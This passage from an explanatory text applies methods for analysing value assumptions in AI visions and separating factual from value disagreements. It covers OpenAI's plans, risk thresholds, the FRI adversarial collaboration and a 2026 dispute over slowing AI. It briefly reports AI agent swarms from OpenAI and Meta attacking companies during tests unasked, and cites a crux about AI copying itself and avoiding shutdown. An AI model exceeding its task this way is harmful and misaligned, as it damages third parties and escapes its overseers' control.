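Longer texts express values through their story as much as through their definitions. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who developed the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries, compared how the US and South Korean governments thought about nuclear power (recounted in Mehnert, 2024, *The Futures Circle*). American officials saw themselves as responsible regulators containing a danger, while Korean officials saw nuclear power as a step towards prosperity and national strength, so the two governments had different ideas of what success with the technology meant.

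To find value assumptions systematically, a coder chooses a set of texts and records the reasons, writes down questions before reading, marks every passage that answers one, and compares the answers across texts. Value assumptions tend to appear where an author treats something as plainly good or bad without arguing for it.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev coded one text from each of three groups. For those who fear human extinction they chose *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, they chose *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) stood for critics of AI's present harms. They put four sets of questions to each text, with these results:

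| Category | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Machines beyond human control could wipe out humanity | Growth leads to abundance for all | Communities shape technology and may refuse it |
| Winners and losers | Those who control the machines gain briefly, then everybody loses | Builders lead, markets benefit everyone, regulators get in the way | Elites win now; marginalised people should share power |
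| Science and technology | A source of progress that may escape its makers | The answer to every material problem | Political, and answerable to community needs |
| Inevitability or choice | Catastrophe, unless governments agree to stop or strictly limit development | Prosperity, if nobody obstructs markets | Deeper inequality, unless communities resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that they present the future as largely fixed. The last row of the table doesn't quite support this. Each entry has an "unless" or an "if", and someone who thinks the outcome depends on what people do isn't a determinist in the usual sense. The coding better supports a narrower finding they also report, that the only way out in each text is the author's own. Readers can then ask what other ways out there might be.

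The corpus is also very small. One prominent text can't show how varied a group is, and some of the differences may come from comparing different kinds of text, since DAIR's is about how to conduct research and Andreessen's is about civilisation. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot and admit they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. They also describe a study by Bakiner (2023) of 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act, which is a much better basis for describing how different groups think.

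Barkett went the other way in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, reading only the two 2024 essays by Altman and Amodei but reading them very closely. He identifies four moves that both make:

- In "self-exemption", the writer disowns the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei begins by criticising grandiose talk about AI and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
- "Teleological naturalization" presents the decisions of particular companies as the next step in history. Altman reduces years of rival research programmes and investment to "deep learning worked".
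- "Qualified acknowledgment" admits a risk without letting it change the forecast. Altman raises the loss of jobs, then observes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- "Implicit indispensability" describes a future that people can't reach without the company's technology, while leaving out its revenue, investors and competitors.

These codes identify what a story treats as settled, which a comparison of definitions would miss, but they can't show whether the forecasts are true. Barkett limits his claim to firms in the same position as these two and notes that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity.

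Coders need fresh evidence from each new text before applying a code. Altman made the fourth move in 2024, but it is harder to find in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), where he mentions that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, and writes that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone.

### Vision assessment

Technology assessment is research that advises parliaments and the public about the effects of new technology. Around 2000, its practitioners had to address visions that they could not use for forecasting. Lösch's *Vision Assessment sozio-epistemischer Praktiken* describes how the German parliament's technology assessment office had to take a position on self-replicating machines and a world-ending "grey goo" in a study of nanotechnology. These ideas sounded like science fiction and were too vague and disputed for anyone to build sound scenarios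 from them, but they were influencing research policy and serious newspapers, particularly in the United States.

An early statement of the alternative was *Vision Assessment* (2000), a collection edited by John Grin and Armin Grunwald. Grunwald later divided the work into three steps:

1. Analysis works out what meaning people give to a technology that doesn't yet exist.
2. Evaluation examines the claims to knowledge and the norms behind that meaning.
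3. Management advises politicians and the public, so that they treat the vision as something to negotiate and don't mistake it for a forecast.

For example, OpenAI's recent plan *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. Analysis reduces the comparison to an if-then statement: if everyone has AI, then ordinary life will improve as it did when the power lines came. Evaluation identifies a factual assumption, that the benefits of AI will spread in a similar way, and a view of what improvement is, which includes less drudgery, longer lives, higher incomes and more freedom to pursue one's own aims. Evaluation also means asking why electricity is the right comparison. For safety, the plan uses the car, which societies made acceptable with seat belts and driving licences. Electricity and the car are both technologies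 that people kept and spread. A writer who began with asbestos would be more likely to recommend restrictions. Electricity may still be the better comparison, but the choice needs an argument. Management might then consist of giving the council both the electricity and asbestos comparisons, with the reasons for each.

Grunwald's later version is hermeneutic, meaning that it treats visions as evidence about the people who hold them now. He asks, among other things, what hidden premises a vision has, where it comes from historically and what we can learn about ourselves from it. Mehnert finds these questions overwhelming together and groups them into three stages borrowed from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur. An analyst looks first at the culture behind a vision, then at how its makers put it together, including their metaphors and choice of medium, and finally at what audiences do with it. Even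 the phrase "emerging technology" is a metaphor. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann observed that it suggests a rising tide, so people ask when the technology will arrive and forget to ask why or whether it should. Nordmann also recommends removing the date from a vision and approaching it as a tourist might, as a description of another world. Ruth and Daniel could then discuss whether they would want to live there before they argue about how likely it is.

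According to Lösch, a vision can affect events even when few people believe in it, so reading its content closely is not enough. Researchers also study what it does in practice. A vision connects present problems with an imagined future, gives people with different interests something to discuss, coordinates what they do, and puts pressure on them to take a position.

For example, someone who had studied only OpenAI's charter would have missed a second meaning of AGI, in the company's contract with Microsoft, on which billions of dollars depended. From 2019, the companies limited Microsoft's commercial rights to the period before AGI, so they needed a more precise definition than the charter's. The reported profit test provided one. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent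 of OpenAI's technological progress, which Willison interprets as the end of the AGI clause.

Vision assessment reveals such uses and the history behind a vision. But it is slow and often depends on documents and meetings that outsiders can't see. Mehnert describes research of this kind as "often rather erratic", and two competent interpreters may trace the same vision to different sources. Managing a vision adds another difficulty, because analysts who help reshape it are no longer only observers.

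### Boundary questions

No plan can take account of everything, so planners have to decide which people and facts to count. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss planning theorist, called these decisions "boundary judgements" in *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983). He set out twelve questions to expose them, in four groups about who benefits, who decides, whose knowledge counts, and who is affected without having a say. The user asks each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be, and looks for gaps between the answers.

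Here is a short version for the plan by Altman and Pachocki, with one question from each group:

| Question | What is the case | What Altman and Pachocki think ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | People and firms that use OpenAI's products, and its investors | Everyone on Earth |
| Who decides? | OpenAI set the plan's three main goals | People, institutions and societies, as well as companies |
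| Whose knowledge counts? | OpenAI's researchers, increasingly with the help of AI systems | Human judgement, under public oversight |
| Who is affected without a say? | For example, workers whose jobs change although they never use the products | An international organisation could slow development, but the plan gives these workers no role in it |

The second row has the widest gap. In *Our principles*, Altman also writes that democratic processes, and not just AI labs, should make the key decisions about AI, yet neither document describes a process that could have changed OpenAI's goals. Companies often publish aims they haven't reached, so the gap doesn't prove insincerity, but a council could reasonably ask what OpenAI plans to do about it.

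More than one person can also fill in the "ought" column. Daniel might answer the first question with "people whose neighbours rely on their work", which would reveal a value disagreement with Altman that neither of them had stated.

Ulrich meant the questions for ordinary citizens as well as planners, since technical expertise doesn't settle whom a plan ought to serve. They are the quickest of the four procedures, and a council could finish them in an evening. They are particularly useful for finding people the text leaves out. But the "is" answers often require facts from outside the text, and there is no clear point at which to stop listing the people a plan affects. An author who doesn't mention future generations may have dismissed their interests or may only have been keeping the essay short.

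### Replacing a premise

An assumption can be present in a text without supporting anything. The premise-replacement test shows whether a recommendation depends on it:

1. Write down the recommendation and the reasons the author gives.
2. Add the weakest premises that would make the recommendation follow, and mark them as additions.
3. Replace the value premise with a rival that an informed person could hold, and keep everything else.
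4. See whether the recommendation still follows.
5. If it doesn't, check whether the author has another argument for it.

Altman and Pachocki argue that AI should be available to everyone because technology has reliably delivered prosperity. They also make it one of OpenAI's goals to give every person on Earth "a personal AGI". They don't define AGI in the essay, so reading the charter's definition into it is already an interpretation. With that definition, the argument looks like this:

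1. AGI is a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. (The charter's definition.)
2. Technology has been a reliable way to deliver prosperity. (Stated.)
3. AGI will also make people more prosperous if everyone can use it. (Added; factual.)
4. Everyone should have the use of whatever makes people more prosperous, unless the danger outweighs the gain. (Added; value.)
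5. The danger from giving everyone AGI does not outweigh the gain. (Added; part factual, part value.)
6. So everyone should have AGI.

Line 4 needs the "unless" because Altman and Pachocki don't believe that prosperity justifies every danger. Without it, the premise would be easier to attack but would misrepresent their view. They want an international organisation that could help to slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary, and in *Our principles* Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI must "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

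If Daniel replaces line 4 with his own premise about being needed at work, and ranks it above extra income, line 6 no longer follows. When every household has a system that does most paid work better than he does, his neighbours have less reason to rely on him, and he could conclude that the town should restrict what such systems do for hire. Altman and Pachocki's recommendation therefore depends on a value they did not defend in this argument.

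Daniel's result also depends on the definition. If "AGI" meant a system that helped people do their own jobs better, his premise might favour giving it to everyone. Altman and Pachocki write that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. That picture fits a helpful assistant more easily than it fits the charter's system, which counts as AGI because it outperforms people. The test shows a tension between the company's definition and its plan, but not a contradiction, because someone could own a system that outperforms them and still set its goals.

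If line 4 instead becomes "the people who have least should come first", part of the recommendation still follows. Everyone may get AGI in the end, but poorer people should get it first while computing power is scarce. If Ruth uses "people should be free to use any tool that doesn't seriously harm others", and accepts that AGI is such a tool, the whole recommendation still follows and she no longer needs the lines about prosperity. She and Altman would then support the same policy for different reasons.

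The last step matters here because Altman and Pachocki give a second argument for wide access. They believe that concentrated power makes societies fragile, that shared power makes them more resilient and free, and that access to AI helps spread it. Daniel's objection doesn't address this argument, whose weak point seems to be factual. A customer who rents a system has less power than the company that runs it, since the company can raise the price or withdraw the service. To decide whether access spreads power, a council would need to know who controls the systems as well as who uses them.

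The test is easy to misuse, because almost any recommendation loses its support if the replacement premise is strange enough. If the replacement were "Prosperity is bad for people", line 6 would lose its support, but we would learn nothing about it. The replacement should be able to pass the tests of facts, coherence and justification. Even then, the test shows only that the recommendation depends on the original premise, which may still be the better of the two.

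### How the work goes wrong

The most common mistake is to attribute values to authors that they don't hold. For example, the charter's definition leaves out caring for a parent at home, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders think such care is worthless. Altman and Pachocki list help with the care of an ageing parent among the good things AI can do. People can object to the omission without attributing contempt to anyone. Analysts can detect the mistake when other passages by the same author conflict with the supposed value, or when people who agree with the author don't recognise it as theirs. To correct it, they can search for those passages, ask a supporter to restate the argument, and choose the weakest premise that completes it. If several premises would do, they should list them all.

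Another mistake is to treat every forecast as ideology. Altman and Pachocki expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its own researchers. The prediction may well attract investors, which is a reason to examine it carefully but doesn't make it false. Once somebody defines "significant" as a number, the company's records could show whether the prediction came true. Lösch likewise warns against seeing visions only as the strategic tools of particular groups or as the ideology of a political and economic order.

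A reading makes this error when nothing in the text could count against it. Barkett comes close to this. He argues that an author who admits a risk is absorbing it into an optimistic story, and that an author who keeps quiet about his company is making it seem indispensable. It is hard to see what Amodei could have written to avoid both charges. Barkett does offer a way to tell ordinary caution from self-exemption, by asking whether an admission narrows the claims that follow it or opens up real alternatives. Altman's remark about trading empowerment for resilience partly passes this test, because it describes a situation in which OpenAI would change course, although he doesn't say how bad things would have to get. Coders can guard against the error by writing down in advance what would count against their reading.

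Analysts also have values, and a hidden one can distort every code. Signs of one include loaded category names, such as "doomer" or "propaganda", and a habit of scrutinising only one's opponents. Oldenburg and Papyshev openly state their own position that governments should judge ideas about AI by their practical consequences and concentrate on observable outcomes. This view is reasonable but not neutral. It favours acting on harms that people can already see over acting on a catastrophe that would happen only once, so MIRI would dispute it. Because Oldenburg and Papyshev state their position, readers can take it into account when they see MIRI described as fatalistic. For a stronger check, an analyst can ask someone who disagrees to apply the same questions to the analyst's own report. Ruth and Daniel could also code the texts that the other admires.

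Finally, coders may disagree with each other. Simple percentages can hide this. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each read the same 100 passages and mark whether the author presents the future as open or inevitable. Each marks 80 as open and 20 as inevitable, and they agree on 80 passages. That sounds good, but two people who marked passages at random in those proportions would agree on about 68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

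κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the coders agreed on only 10 of the 30 passages that at least one of them called inevitable. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a related measure, advised researchers to rely on codes that score at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from scores between 0.667 and 0.8.

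Neither of the two coding studies reports such a check. Barkett coded alone, so his four moves remain a plausible interpretation until other people find them independently. Coders usually resolve disagreements by discussing the passages they marked differently, rewriting the instructions and coding a fresh set. They often find that a category was vague. For example, "inevitable" might have covered both "AI will come whatever we do" and "AI will come unless we stop it", and splitting the category would remove much of the disagreement.

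Coders may disagree even when their instructions are clear. Suppose Ruth reads "nobody will need to work" as a promise and Daniel reads it as a threat. The author may not have made clear which was meant, so Ruth and Daniel should record both readings and ask the author, if available, rather than take a majority vote or average their codes.

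## Telling disagreements about values from disagreements about facts

Once the council has a list of assumptions, it should sort them into assumptions about facts and assumptions about values before it deliberates. Evidence can narrow a dispute about incomes but not one about whether a life without work is good, so a council that skips the sorting may pay for a study that can't answer its question.

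A simple first test is to ask each person whether they would still recommend the same thing if the other were right about the facts. If not, the factual question is a crux for that person. The test is harder to apply when the facts are probabilities, because a small chance of disaster may be too high for one person and acceptable to another. Some arithmetic helps to separate each person's estimate of the probability from their judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

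### The highest risk worth taking

Suppose a national consultation asks the town whether a company should go ahead with a much more powerful AI system. Success would be worth an amount B, catastrophe would cost L, and refusing would leave things as they are, which counts as zero. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p)B − pL

Going ahead is better than refusing when this is above zero, which is the case when

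p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is a threshold, the highest risk worth taking. The probability p is a factual estimate. B and L also depend partly on facts, such as how many diseases AI would cure, but putting cures and deaths on one scale requires a value judgement, and so does setting the threshold.

Let Ruth put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and Daniel at 20%. (These were the median estimates of two groups of forecasters at the end of a study described below.) The values of B and L here are invented:

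| Size of the loss | Threshold | Ruth (0.12%) | Daniel (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 999B | 0.1% | Refuse | Refuse |
| L = 99B | 1% | Go ahead | Refuse |
| L = 3B | 25% | Go ahead | Go ahead |

In each row, Ruth and Daniel have the same values. Daniel thinks catastrophe is more than 160 times as likely as Ruth does, but this factual disagreement leads them to different verdicts only in the middle row.

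Their values could also differ. If Ruth's threshold were 0.1% and Daniel's 25%, Ruth would refuse even though she thinks the danger is tiny, and Daniel would go ahead even though he thinks it is large. Nobody could work out either person's estimate from their vote.

Now suppose Ruth's threshold is 1% and Daniel's is 0.1%, so she votes yes and he votes no. Ruth would change her vote if Daniel persuaded her that the risk was 20%, but Daniel would still vote no if she persuaded him that it was 0.12%, because that is above his threshold. The probability is therefore a crux only for Ruth, and better forecasts could change her vote but not his.

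### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are. If the company's customers got most of B while everyone on Earth was exposed to L, the threshold would be the same as if the same people got the gains and faced the danger. The formula also ignores consent. A patient may accept a 1% chance of dying in an operation, but a surgeon may not operate on someone who refuses, however good the odds.

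Some values may not fit on the scale. Representative Casar, for example, seems to hold that no benefit could justify a system beyond human control. It is more accurate to record such a premise as a limit on the options, and use the arithmetic only for those that remain, than to record it as a very large L. Making L infinite would set the threshold at zero, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance would rule the system out, and hardly anyone believes that it should.

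A single number may also overstate how precisely the probability is known. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) If a die has a star on one side and might have stars on three others, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. CSET recommends reporting both the lower number, called "belief", and the upper number, called "plausibility". If the council's range for catastrophe ran from 0.12% to 20%, a threshold of 0.1% or 25% would still give a clear answer. With a threshold of 1%, the council would have to decide whether to go by the low end or the high end, and that decision would rest on another value assumption, about how cautious to be.

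Finally, the choice is seldom just between going ahead and refusing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how carefully people build it. We can add this to the model. Suppose waiting would lower the risk from p to q, at a cost of D in lost benefits, whatever happened afterwards. Waiting is then better than going ahead at once when

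(p − q)(B + L) > D

Suppose D is 2% of B. With a threshold of 1%, B + L is 100B, so waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.02 percentage points. Ruth would go ahead if the only alternative were to refuse, but she would rather wait if waiting removed more than a sixth of the 0.12% risk she sees. With a threshold of 25%, waiting would have to cut the risk by more than half a percentage point, which is more than the whole risk on Ruth's estimate but a small part of Daniel's 20%. Two people who both want to build the system may therefore disagree about the pace.

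### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

An adversarial collaboration is a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2023. Nine of the eleven "sceptics" were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in the field. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community.

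For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Over that time, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. Outside events contributed to the fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

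Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

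FRI also asked the participants for cruxes, which in this project were questions whose answers would change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. Most would be answered by 2030. One of the best asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics' best questions tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group's were more often about alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, a favourite topic of public debate, was not a strong crux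 for either group.

Resolving even a good crux may not change a decision. To show how informative the better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe someone who puts the risk at 25% and would lower that to 6.2% after one answer or raise it to 29.7% after the other. If the highest risk this person would accept is 10%, they would go ahead after the first answer but not the second. If it is 1%, they would refuse either way. Which factual questions are worth the council's money therefore depends on this threshold, which is a value assumption.

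The two groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both the period and the list of outcomes changed, so we can't tell how much each narrowed the gap, but the result suggests that part of the original disagreement was about when things would go wrong.

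FRI chose only 22 participants, and chose them because they disagreed, so the project's results don't show how experts in general are divided. FRI also asked about probabilities and not about what risk would be acceptable, so the results can't show that values don't matter. Some of the sceptics' remarks suggest that they do. One said that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought policy should be the same for a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as for a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". If that participant would accept only risks below 1%, settling whether the risk is 1% or 25% wouldn't change what they think governments should do.

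### Why factual disagreements last

People may still disagree after 80 hours because they started with different beliefs about the facts, even if they share the same values. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people must have the same estimates if they start with the same beliefs and each knows the other's present estimates, knows that the other knows, and so on. This seems to imply that any remaining disagreement is about values, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is problematic.

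The two groups in FRI's project did reason from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. These starting points concern how the world works and what counts as good evidence about it, so they aren't value assumptions, but no single observation can settle them either. Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, warn in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

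Other projects suggest the result wasn't a fluke. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in an earlier, longer FRI tournament moved neither specialists nor superforecasters much, even with incentives to share their best arguments. Scientists in adversarial collaborations on other subjects report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% that nobody had, and 41% that it was complicated. Some of the last group had learned under what conditions each side's theory held, which is useful even if nobody gives up a theory.

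Most of FRI's cruxes can't be scored until 2030, but relevant evidence has started to appear. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. This is closer to the real-world demonstration that the sceptics wanted than anything they had in 2023. It doesn't by itself answer the question about METR, whose examples were copying and avoiding shutdown, and some of the eleven sceptics might not accept it as a demonstration.

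You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, according to a September 2025 follow-up to the earlier tournament, the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems then achieved. The page is unsigned, so it is weak evidence. If this is right, we should trust the superforecasters' short-term forecasts of AI progress less. Their error is weaker evidence about catastrophe by 2100, because the participants in the 2023 project didn't regard progress in many AI abilities as a strong crux.

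### Rivals who wrote down what they share

Two very different accounts of the future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes AI transforming the world within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI's likely effects to those of electricity and the internet. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop where several of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

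The first five of the statement's eleven points are mainly factual. For example, all five authors thought AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that it probably wouldn't match top humans at virtually everything before 2029. The date was a close call for the three who wrote *AI 2027*. Their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than when they published the scenario. The two sides still disagreed about what limits progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can't learn to do most jobs without long experience in the real world, but the other three expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research.

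The other six points are mainly about what to do. AI systems should not yet control anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. Companies should tell the public about their safety measures and let independent auditors check them. A secret, rapid increase in AI's abilities would be dangerous. The authors could agree on these points because they think these measures are sensible whichever forecast is right, much as Ruth and Daniel both refused in the first row of the table.

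But agreement between rivals doesn't make a claim true. All five expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. If the claim holds up and the model needed little human help, both sides were wrong. Five authors also can't speak for people with other values. They agree that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, but Daniel might well dispute this because he wants to keep some jobs for people.

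Separating facts from values is also useful while the two sides still disagree. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, members of the *AI 2027* team reject six claims they attribute to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Evidence could test the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on its progress. The claim that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible" needs a definition before anyone can test it. Whether control without alignment would be sufficient depends partly on facts and partly on how much risk is acceptable. The last two claims are about whether society should give "speculative" risks lower priority and whether it should prepare for risks that aren't immediate. More data on AI would help with these, but someone would still have to decide how much to spend now on a danger that may never arrive.

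Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, propose two preconditions for benefiting from AI that they hope opposing camps can work on together. One is a way for people to live with AI while keeping "meaningful agency", and the other is enough stability between competing powers to make that possible. Whether stability is necessary is a factual question, but what makes agency meaningful is a question of value that Ruth and Daniel would probably answer differently.

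### The dispute over pace in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk supported him, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and President Trump did not. Much of the disagreement was about facts, though the press presented it as a quarrel between caution and speed.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was now helping to build its successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly aligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He also believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. These are all factual assumptions. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because researchers couldn't learn much from studying models as weak as those of the time. In the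 formula for waiting, he has raised his estimate of p − q, and his values needn't have changed.

His main value assumption is that greater safety is worth some delay in AI's benefits. He takes the harm of delay seriously, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also sets the condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

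Zuckerberg answered that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, as reported in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (2026). "Responsibility" is a value term, but the claim about incentives is factual. Zuckerberg supported the factual claim by saying that customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for harm, as Mathur reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026). His example was Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for several months without asking competitors to do the same. In an August essay, he had named some of his values, including individual empowerment and a balance of power. He had also claimed, as a matter of fact, that a policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously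 damage the country's lead, as quoted in Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*.

The Muse delay shows that one company can slow down alone, but not that every company will when it needs to. Punto Informatico also reports that in early August another Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, attacked a real company during a test, so good incentives did not prevent that failure. Liability is also limited because a court can't make a company pay more than it owns, and the worst accidents could cost far more.

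Trump's premises are harder to sort because he stated them in slogans. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told reporters whoever wins with AI wins. This mixes a prediction that the leading country will gain a decisive advantage with the judgement that national advantage is what matters most. He also wrote that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that only China was happy about the opposition to AI. Both are factual claims, although CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) notes that it isn't clear which rules he meant. His claim that AI safety concerns are a hoax, reported in TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026), is also factual. In another post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Only control AI needs is high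 IQ President'*, he compared America's lead in AI to a golden goose that nobody should kill.

A council that wanted to take a position could turn these premises into questions:

| Question | Kind | Whose recommendation might change? |
|---|---|---|
| Would an extra year or two greatly reduce the risk? | Factual | Amodei's, if it wouldn't |
| Would a coordinated slowdown let China overtake the US? | Factual | Amodei's, if it would; perhaps the other two's, if it wouldn't |
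| Do customers and courts make every company careful enough? | Factual, apart from "enough" | Zuckerberg's, if they don't |
| Are the reported dangers real? | Factual | Perhaps Trump's, if they are |
| How long may cures wait for the sake of safety? | Value | Anyone's |
| Who should set the pace? | Mainly value | Anyone's |

All three men want the United States to stay ahead of China, so that shared value can't explain why they disagree. The second question matters to each of them, and the council could ask experts about chips, espionage and the speed of Chinese laboratories. It could also ask whether China would join a slowdown, though the early signs were poor. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

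The last two questions are the ones to keep for deliberation. Amodei, Zuckerberg and Trump left them largely unanswered in September, and none gave a number for the risk he would accept. Ezra Karger, one of the leaders of the FRI project, sees the same gap in policy debates generally. He says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that participants in hearings and workshops assume the risks are big enough to matter but rarely state the estimate they start from.

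### Cases that are hard to sort

Some premises that look factual depend on value judgments about how to define their terms. In the FRI project, an "existential catastrophe" meant either human extinction or a collapse that lasted at least a million years, with a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million. By that definition, a disaster that killed 60% of humanity would not count if the survivors recovered, and neither would a permanent dictatorship over a rich and populous world. The 0.12% and 20% estimates rely on this narrow definition. Someone who considers lasting tyranny as bad as extinction would want a wider one, and would probably give higher estimates without changing any of their beliefs about AI.

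A council can still use probabilities by agreeing on a list of separate outcomes, such as extinction, mass death and the permanent loss of self-government, and asking experts how likely each one is. Ruth and Daniel can then decide for themselves which ones are catastrophes and how much each matters. The descriptions should be as neutral as possible, which takes care. For example, FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. Rosenberg and colleagues note that not every participant would have seen that outcome as bad, even though it may sound like a disaster.

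People's wishes can also influence their beliefs about facts. Someone who wants a conclusion may accept weak evidence for it and demand much stronger evidence against it, usually without noticing. Many of those involved in the September dispute had interests at stake. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* that Anthropic and OpenAI had filed in June to sell shares to the public. Vice President Vance said AI companies begging for regulation felt to him like a "Trojan horse". But Zuckerberg's company would also have to obey a binding slowdown, and Trump had tied his own record to America's lead, so it would be odd to scrutinise only Amodei's claims.

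Loyalty may have a similar effect. In the FRI project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people see a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but they can't rule out conformity.

To check whether a disagreement is about facts, a council can ask its members to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Ruth wants a life without compulsory work, so she may be too quick to believe that incomes will hold up. Daniel dislikes that future, so he may be too quick to believe that the owners of the machines will keep the savings. They could agree now to look at household incomes in a neighbouring town in two years, and each could write down what figure would change their mind. If the figure goes against one of them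 and that person finds a new reason to distrust it, the council should ask whether their disagreement was about values rather than incomes.

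## Setting competing visions side by side

Once the council has separated facts from values, it can compare whole visions. The result depends heavily on which visions it chooses. If it compares a cheerful forecast with a gloomy one, almost everybody will prefer the cheerful one, and Ruth and Daniel will learn nothing about what divides them.

### Choosing the set

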